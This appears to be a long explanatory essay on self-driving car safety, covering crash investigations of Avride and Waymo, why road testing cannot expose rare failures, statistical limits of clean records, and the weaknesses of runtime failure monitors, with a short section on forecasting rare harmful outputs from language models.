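### The human supervisor does not intervene

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) counts 16 crashes between December 2025 and April 2026 involving cars run by Avride, a company with a fleet of about 200. All happened in Dallas or Austin, Texas, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. They caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. In videos of the crashes, investigators saw cars change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

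The videos are good evidence of what the cars did. When NHTSA opened the inquiry in May 2026, it only suspected that the software was too assertive and not competent enough. Avride has said that other road users set off many of the events.

In August, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. The company acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the system could make wrong sideways moves "with high confidence" and leave the operator too little time to correct them. In Tempe, by contrast, the operator was looking down. Avride's explanation warrants some caution because the company employs or oversees the people whose attention is in question, but the timing makes it believable. A car moving sideways at one metre per second closes a one-metre gap in one second. A wrong lane change begins like a correct one, so even an attentive operator may spend much of that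 second deciding whether to intervene.

The recall covers only sideways moves, although the videos also show cars hitting things straight ahead. Avride counts 21 incidents but doesn't explain why NHTSA's opening summary lists 16.

Avride says that three software releases between January and March had already fixed the problem, and that the last of them had reached every car by 27 April. Yet its safety team did not identify the problem until 13 August. NHTSA had demanded information in June, and Avride then reviewed the crashes together with its records of near misses and disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stopped driving, often because an operator took over. It seems that Avride's engineers had changed the relevant behaviour before its safety team recognised the individual events as one defect. A regular review of the same records might have connected those events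 months earlier.

Two later documents complicate the claim that the problem was over by April. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) limits the affected software to versions before the first January release, whereas Avride's report includes every version before a July release that adds a collision warning for the operator. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report filed in June, in which an Avride car collided with a passenger car while changing lanes. The Avride car was running release RC-03-27, which, judging by its number, came after RC-03-26, the last of the three corrective releases. The report does not establish who was at fault, and one crash can't show that the repair failed.

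### The surroundings change for the whole fleet

A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Some cars, however, requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

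Such a system works as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute, and more and more cars stand at junctions even though none has malfunctioned. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about five minutes to reach a worker.

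Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. Its cars recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo said the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of stops caused by dark signals.

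The city described more serious effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gave the views of the police, fire and emergency departments. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city accepted that it could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but thought its records undercounted the problems because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

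There is little dispute about the immediate cause. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said a surge in requests had caused both the slow remote assistance and the hotline delays, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The event that stranded the cars had therefore also slowed the hotline for reporting them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, although the staffing mattered because the software needed confirmation.

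There had been earlier signs. Waymo detected dark traffic signals from noon and said its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first hours. But when firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. at the electrical substation where the power cut began, they found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. More than six months before, during another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response. A drill simulating hundreds of simultaneous requests would have exposed the limit without a power cut.

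Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in its cars' requests about dark traffic signals. It can also tell its cars about a regional outage so they don't need to ask for help, as a company manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). These changes deal with power cuts, but other events can also cause many cars to get stuck at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

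### Which failures leave a trace?

The five cases differ in what an engineer would find in the records and in how much of it would look normal:

| Case | Likely trace in the records | Why it can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | The car detects water and keeps moving | Slowing down is a common response to doubt, and shallow water does no harm |
| Poor visibility | Camera images, perhaps with no alert or a late one | A missing alert looks the same as a clear view |
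| Towed pickup | The pickup does not follow its predicted path | Small prediction errors are routine |
| Avride's lane changes | Near misses and operator takeovers | A successful takeover looks like supervision working |
| Power cut | More requests and longer waits | Each request is routine |

The flood and pickup failures are the easiest to search for because two entries from a single car conflict, though engineers still have to think of comparing them. The Avride and power-cut failures show up only when someone counts takeovers or requests across the fleet, since a single one means little. Reviewers could take their time with Avride's pooled records, but a count of requests during a power cut is useful only if it reaches someone within minutes.

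Poor visibility is the hardest case because the monitor that should have recorded the problem is what failed. If it doesn't detect that glare has blinded a camera, it logs no alert, and engineers searching the alerts will miss the trip. They need evidence from outside the monitor, such as a driver braking suddenly, a reviewer looking at the images, or another sensor detecting a vehicle that the cameras missed.

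## Why does testing not find rare failures before release?

Road testing finds common failures quickly, but a failure that happens a tenth as often takes about ten times as many miles to find. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can't drive enough miles to test for them before release. Waymo's cars had covered several million driverless miles before two of them hit the badly towed pickup in Phoenix, so a one-million-mile test would probably have missed that situation.

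### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per mile, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of driving N miles without a failure is then e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996). If a fleet drives N miles without a failure, testers can therefore rule out any rate above 3/N with 95% confidence. For example, three million miles without a failure put the upper limit at one failure per million miles.

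A 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of tests this long would end without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how safe the system seemed before the test.

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. It used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to do so without a death. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

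Even then, the test would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars would have to drive to meet stricter standards, and did the same for less severe outcomes:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
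| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars caused only 5% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles of driving, because the two death rates would be almost equal.

All these figures assume that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later, that the software stays the same, that someone recognises every failure, and that failures are independent. The Phoenix crashes were not independent, because both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as known and fixed, though they noted that it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. If human drivers keep getting safer, cars that match them at the start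 of a very long test may be worse by the end.

Fleets have grown since 2016. At about two million miles a week, Waymo drives 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. But it carries paying passengers on those miles, so it collects this evidence after release.

Aircraft makers have to meet an even stricter target. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the limit for catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft at about one in a billion flight hours. Testing a single copy of the system for that long would take roughly 115,000 years, so the aviation industry also examines the design. If engineers have good reasons to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours of testing without failure support a forecast of about 10n more hours without failure. Without that prior confidence, the same test gives only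 even odds of another n hours without failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby think developers cannot currently use this shortcut for machine-learned components, because these components learn their behaviour from examples and developers cannot understand how they work in enough detail. A self-driving car company may still be able to use it for simpler parts, such as the software that controls the brakes.

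### Could Cruise have seen its failure earlier?

After the San Francisco dragging, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations before it arrived at its estimate of one such collision every 10 to 100 million miles. If T is the average distance between such events, the chance of at least one in M miles is 1 − e^(−M/T). Cruise's recall report does not give the fleet's driverless mileage, so the table uses several possible totals:

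| Driverless miles | Chance of at least one event if T is 10 million miles | If T is 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 5 million | 39% | 5% |
| 10 million | 63% | 10% |
| 30 million | 95% | 26% |
| 300 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

Cruise's fleet would have had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the fault in five million miles of driving. Cruise would have needed 30 to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, so it would have been unreasonable to expect ordinary driving to expose the fault before release.

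The crash is weak evidence for or against Cruise's range. One crash in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 million to 200 million miles for the average distance between such crashes. The range therefore depends on the data review and simulations, which the recall report describes in only a sentence or two. A company has an interest in finding that its failures are rare, although Cruise gave this estimate as one of its reasons for pausing the fleet.

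How often such a failure happens also depends on the size of the fleet, which Cruise's chief executive ignored in calling it "extremely rare". If a fleet drives two million miles a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles will happen about every five weeks, and one that occurs once in 100 million miles will happen about once a year.

The failure was rare mostly because the situation that triggered it was rare. Once a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car, the car may have been quite likely to respond wrongly. A track test with a dummy in that position might have exposed the fault in an afternoon, but someone would have had to think of testing that situation.

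### Why many rare hazards can be common together

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that there are too many dangerous situations for a company to think of and test them all. He uses "edge case" for anything that the training data under-represents, including unusual combinations of ordinary things. Suppose a car comes to a stop sign and a person has a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data will include people, poles and stop signs, but may not include enough examples of the combination.

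According to Koopman, rare failures have a *heavy tail*, meaning that each is so unlikely that it is probably missing from the data, but there are so many of them that their total risk is too large to ignore. He compares this to studying a million lottery tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The sample would almost certainly contain no grand prize.

Testing does less to reduce a car's failure rate when the failures come from many rare faults than when they come from a few common ones. Suppose two cars each have a serious failure once every million miles on average. The first has ten faults, each causing a failure once in 10 million miles. The second has 1,000 faults, each causing a failure once in a billion miles. In 10 million miles of testing, each car will fail about ten times. Engineers will find about six of the first car's faults, and repairing them will cut its failure rate by more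 than half. They will find about ten of the second car's faults, and repairing them will cut its failure rate by only about 1%.

Engineers can get some idea of how many of a car's faults are still hidden by counting how often the same kind of serious failure recurs. If almost every serious failure is of a new kind, most of the faults are still hidden.

Koopman does not measure how heavy the tail is for real fleets, and his claim is hard to refute because he counts any mistake by the car as an edge case unless the equipment is defective. The recalls partly support his claim. Deep water, towed pickups and freeway construction zones have little in common, which fits it. But Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and a company can learn from a failure that repeats. Koopman concludes that catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all, and that companies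 will meanwhile depend on remote workers.

### Why a software update weakens old evidence

The 3/N limit applies to one version of the software. Suppose a fleet covers two million miles a week and receives a major release every six weeks. If engineers counted only miles driven with the current release, they would have at most 12 million. Even with no failures in those miles, they could rule out only rates above one failure per four million miles.

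Miles driven on earlier releases are still evidence about a new release, because most of the software stays the same. But they count only if the changes did no harm, and even a small chance that they did can greatly raise the estimated failure rate. Suppose earlier driving has established a rate of one serious failure per 100 million miles, and a new release has a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes a serious failure every million miles. That chance adds an expected one failure per 100 million miles, which doubles the estimated rate.

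Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with its August 2025 software release, which combined features in a new way. Miles driven before that release were evidence about the old combination and could not show how the new one would behave.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to build up evidence in stages, called *bootstrapping*. A company starts with a small fleet and needs confidence only in the first year, then uses that year's clean record to support a forecast for the next year and a larger fleet. The method relies on the future being like the past, so software updates, among other things, can undermine it. It also exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. Koopman has objected to this, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable.

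A company can instead measure exposure by the number of releases. If it has issued 50 releases and none has introduced a serious fault, then by the same rule of three, the chance of a bad release is no more than about 6%. This is useful evidence about how the company develops and checks its software, but a 6% risk per release would be high for a fleet that receives several releases a year.

### What Waymo's average record shows

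Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records for the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

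On these figures, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%. The results differ by type of crash:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
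| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals for these comparisons. Their width depends mainly on the number of Waymo crashes, because the human sample is so much larger. The 82% reduction compares about 183 injury crashes with the roughly 1,024 expected from human drivers. If the human rate is exact, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 79% to 85%. The 95% reduction is based on only about three crashes, compared with an expected 58, so its range is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, with about three expected from human drivers over this distance at the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even if Waymo had no deaths, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that their first test requires.

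Waymo's staff developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles and could separate the results into eleven crash types at 56.7 million miles.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that 22% met that standard. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). With so few crashes, chance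 alone gives Waymo's crash rate a margin of error of about a quarter in either direction.

The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Differences in which crashes count as reportable may explain part of this variation. IIHS also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often, which probably explains why rear-end crashes fell less than other types in Waymo's figures.

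Streetsblog USA (2026) called the average human driver far too low a bar for self-driving cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new, heavily equipped cars with old ones mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change the current level of safety, and that nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone.

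Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The second figure should have been much smaller if emergency braking in newer cars accounted for most of Waymo's advantage, so it probably does not. It is still unclear how Waymo compares with alert, sober drivers.

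The results may not apply to other conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get little snow, and that it cannot adjust for the time of day because human mileage is available only as an annual average. It also acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported injuries may not fit each city.

Despite these problems, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. The difference is large, it has persisted as the mileage grew, and an outside institute found it with a different method. Unlike any list of test scenarios, the crash record also includes crashes whose causes nobody had foreseen.

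A fleet's average safety record can stay excellent while the fleet has a dangerous fault. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates are in about 21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per 100 million miles. A fault like Cruise's that caused one such crash per 100 million miles would add only about 5% of the human rate to Waymo's rate, and Waymo could still report about 90% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. A fault ten times as frequent would eventually show in the average, but it would cause fewer than one serious crash in a typical month.

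Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so the comparison leaves out near misses, such as the one in Atlanta, and incidents such as the stopped car that delayed an ambulance. Infobae reports Phil Koopman's complaint that such dashboards can serve as publicity and play down edge cases and traffic jams. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, Koopman (2025) adds that an overall rate can hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another. Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists are evidence against a large shift of risk onto them, but they do not show whether its cars drive negligently. Waymo says the comparison does not establish that its cars are safe enough, and that it decides this before each release with a separate *safety case*, a structured argument supported by test results.

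IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to disclose comparable mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Making rare cases common in simulation

Most road miles are uneventful, so engineers can save a lot of time by simulating only the dangerous moments. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once every 100,000 miles. A simulator can present 10,000 such encounters, which would take a billion miles on the road. If the car crashes in 20 of them, its crash rate is 0.2% per encounter, or one crash every 50 million miles. This is a simple form of *importance sampling*, in which engineers make dangerous cases much more frequent than in reality and then weight the results to correct for the difference.

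Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a test track. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports that the system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also found unsafe situations that nobody had known about. This is a good argument for testing by outsiders, but crashes this frequent are easy to detect, so the results do not show that the same tests would find a fault that appears once in 100 million miles in a mature system.

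The simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of the encounters. In the example above, if drivers cut in ten times as often as assumed, the car will crash ten times as often as the simulation predicts. The simulated sensors and road users must also behave like real ones, and the simulator must include the dangerous situation. Cruise used simulation to estimate how often its fault would recur, but only after the crash had shown its engineers what to simulate.

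### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Language models, which generate text in response to a query, are convenient for studying rare failures because researchers can run them many thousands of times and check a forecast against what happens. As in driving, even rare failures add up with heavy use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries. The estimate also depends on how failure is defined, for instance whether it includes gibberish as well as harmful answers.

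*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses importance sampling. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe model, then weights them by how likely the model under test would be to give the same answers. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

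In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that have not appeared in testing. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, which can be tiny but is seldom zero, instead of recording only whether it did. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

Their method relies on these extreme values following a regular pattern. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. The researchers assume that it will shrink by about a sixth again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 3.5 for the worst in 100,000. They would therefore forecast a chance of about one in 3,000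 for the worst query in 100,000, although the test included only 1,000 queries. In practice, they plot the scores on a scale that makes this pattern a straight line, and fit the line to the ten highest scores.

They tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time. That is impressive for events nobody had seen, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average.

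Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten values are few to base a forecast on, and that their test may be too small to reach the extreme cases. They extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, but real use may require extrapolating much further. They also assumed that users would keep asking the same kinds of questions. Later work suggests that this assumption matters a lot. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the mix of queries.

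Estimates of events too rare to observe are also hard to judge. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for scoring estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and it still works when an estimate is exactly zero. This suits safety work, where the most harmful mistake is to estimate zero for a real danger, but the method helps only if researchers can reliably establish the true probability.

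To apply the same idea, a car company could rank encounters by how close the car came to a collision and extrapolate from the closest ones. This might work for a car that brakes slightly too late, because such errors vary in severity and the mild ones are common. It would probably not have predicted Cruise's failure, because the software chose its response only after a collision. Close calls would therefore not have tested whether it could identify which part of the car had hit someone.

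## Can a system detect its own failure as it happens?

Because testing misses rare failures, companies also use runtime monitors to try to catch them on the road. A monitor doesn't have the correct answer to check the software's output against while the car is driving, so it relies on indirect signs of trouble. It may check the software's confidence, compare the scene with the training data, compare several models or sensors with each other, or apply rules about what is physically possible. All these methods have trouble with the *confident error*, a wrong output that looks normal in every respect the monitor checks.

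### Low confidence

A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula called *softmax* converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The largest share serves as the confidence:

confidence = e^(highest score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

The monitor raises an alarm when the confidence is at or below a chosen threshold, as *Igeood* (2022) sets out.

Suppose the possible labels are pedestrian, cyclist and statue, and the monitor raises an alarm when the software's confidence in its label is below 70%. A blurred pedestrian gets scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the confidence in "pedestrian" is 7.39/11.21, or 66%, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the label is right. A person standing very still gets scores of 1.0, 0 and 6.0. The exponentials are 2.7, 1 and 403.4, so the software labels the person a statue with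 99% confidence, and the monitor raises no alarm.

The formula measures only how far one label is ahead of the others, so it can't show that the object is none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which used this score as a simple starting point for later methods, already called it a "misleading confidence proxy" when used alone.

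The confidence score is even less useful when the software misses an object completely, because a missed object has no label to score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to predict which lidar frames contained a missed road user. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. The confidence score got 44%, worse than the 50% expected from chance. They think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, so the software is usually very confident about at least one of them.

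### Distance from the training data

A neural network represents each image internally as a list of numbers called features. Engineers can record the features of the training images and have a monitor measure how far a new image lies from them. One common measure, the *Mahalanobis distance*, adjusts the distance to the centre of the nearest class for how much that class normally varies. If pedestrians typically vary by 1 unit on one feature and 10 units on another, a gap of 5 units is very unusual on the first but ordinary on the second.

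The Mahalanobis distance fails to detect a new kind of object when the network has never learned the features that distinguish it. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 54% (chance is 50%).

Monitors that measure distance from the training data also miss errors on familiar images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a standard object detector had missed a person in everyday photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection. The photographs were much like the training data, and three monitors designed to detect unfamiliar images scored between 52% and 54%.

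Monitors can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm at unfamiliar but harmless inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checked basic properties such as brightness and rejected images with extreme values. In heavy simulated fog, it reacted to the fog itself, rejecting 96% of the images on which the software failed but also 94% of those on which the software succeeded.

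### Disagreement between models and sensors

Engineers can run several models on the same scene and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. If the models have different designs and training data, they may make different mistakes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes such a monitor for automated vehicles. The monitor flagged inconsistencies between perception models, but its first evaluation was qualitative and gave no detection rates.

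Zimmermann and colleagues tested a related method, a monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. They trained it on examples in which the detector had missed people. It reached an AUROC of 93% on the COCO photographs. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the detector found 85% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64% in all images. In bad-weather images, the figure rose only from 66% to 71%. Training on known failures probably explains much of the monitor's advantage over the three others, which were trained only on successes, but it requires engineers to have already collected many failures.

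A monitor can also raise an alarm when sensors contradict each other, even if it can't tell which is right. For example, glare may blind a camera to something ahead that the radar still detects. But the software has to keep the contradiction visible to the monitor. In Tempe, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, Uber's software merged its sensors' outputs into a single label that kept changing, because its priority scheme preferred first one sensor and then another.

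Comparisons like these miss any error that all the models or sensors share. A van may hide a child from every sensor on the car, and models trained on similar data may all fail to recognise a person in an unusual position. Comparisons also miss errors made after perception, such as the planning fault that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

### Rules about what is possible

Some outputs are wrong in any scene, such as a pedestrian in the open who vanishes or a car that jumps ten metres sideways in a tenth of a second. Engineers can write rules against such outputs by hand and use simple software to check for violations.

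Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, used a driving simulator to test a consistency rule and a monitor meant to catch violations of it. The rule required the software to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the software silently broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In one difficult run, glare made the software lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor flagged the disappearance.

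This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined a failure as breaking the same requirement that the monitor was built to check. In the two failures the monitor missed, the software confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the software must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor on the road could not apply that rule, because it would first have to identify the object as a pedestrian.

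An alarm triggered by repeated label changes might have helped in Tempe. If it had been set to go off after three changes, it would have sounded at least 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 177 feet away and needed roughly 73 feet to stop. This rule is easy to write in hindsight, but its value at the time would have depended on how often labels changed like that on safe trips.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more general check, in which the software continually predicts what its sensors will detect next and flags any large error. For example, if a vehicle it has been tracking suddenly disappears, the software could infer that an undetected object is blocking the view, and slow down or change lanes.

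Rule-based monitors detect only the failures their designers anticipated. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that checked only for immediate driving risks caught none of the faults that made a vehicle fail its mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, because the vehicle was still driving safely.

### How well do current monitors work?

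The most realistic of these tests for a monitor that predicts collisions is in simulation. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, ran Apollo, an open-source driving system developed by Baidu, through highway cut-ins and junctions without protected turns. Their monitor read the outputs of the perception, prediction, planning and control software together, and estimated the risk of a collision in the next three seconds. The table compares it with other monitors, and some of its percentages and counts follow from the published rates by simple arithmetic:

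| Test | Failure to detect | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, real lidar data | Missed road user | 95% of frames | 76% of good frames |
| The same monitor, less sensitive | Missed road user | 50% of frames | 24% of good frames |
| Dario and colleagues, synthetic images | Wrong runway detection | 48% of images | 39% of good images |
| Cheng and colleagues, simulated highway | Coming collision | 25 of 25 runs | 42 of 50 safe runs |
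| Cheng and colleagues, simulated junction | Coming collision | 98 of 99 runs | 26 of 33 safe runs |
| Yang and Wang, simulated driving | Inconsistent pedestrian detection | 29 of 31 runs | 0 of 100 ordinary runs |

Yatbaz and colleagues tested their monitor on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving scenes, and looked only at a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. Using the detector's internal activity over several frames instead of one reduced false alarms from 82% to 76% of good frames. At that setting, about 18% of the monitor's alarms would be right. This is only slightly better than sounding an alarm on every frame, which would be right 15% of the time because that is how often the detector missed something.

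Dario and colleagues combined three monitors: one checked whether the aircraft's position was within the operating domain, one checked the image's appearance, and one checked the software's internal features. Together they rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The internal-feature monitor alone was more selective, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

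The collision monitor did better than the older methods Cheng and colleagues compared it with. But it also flagged most of the safe runs, so it may have flagged some of the crashes by luck. The researchers chose dangerous scenarios, in which a third of the highway runs and three-quarters of the junction runs ended in a collision. Even the safe runs probably included close calls, so false alarms should be less frequent in ordinary traffic, though the test can't show by how much.

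Test design can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a pilot study alone would have shown an improvement ten times larger than its stricter main evaluation did.

### Why even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, and one trip in a million contains a dangerous situation. A monitor catches 99% of these situations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other trips. Each week, there are on average 0.5 dangerous situations, of which the monitor catches 0.495. It also raises about 500 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

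0.495 / (0.495 + 500) ≈ 0.1%

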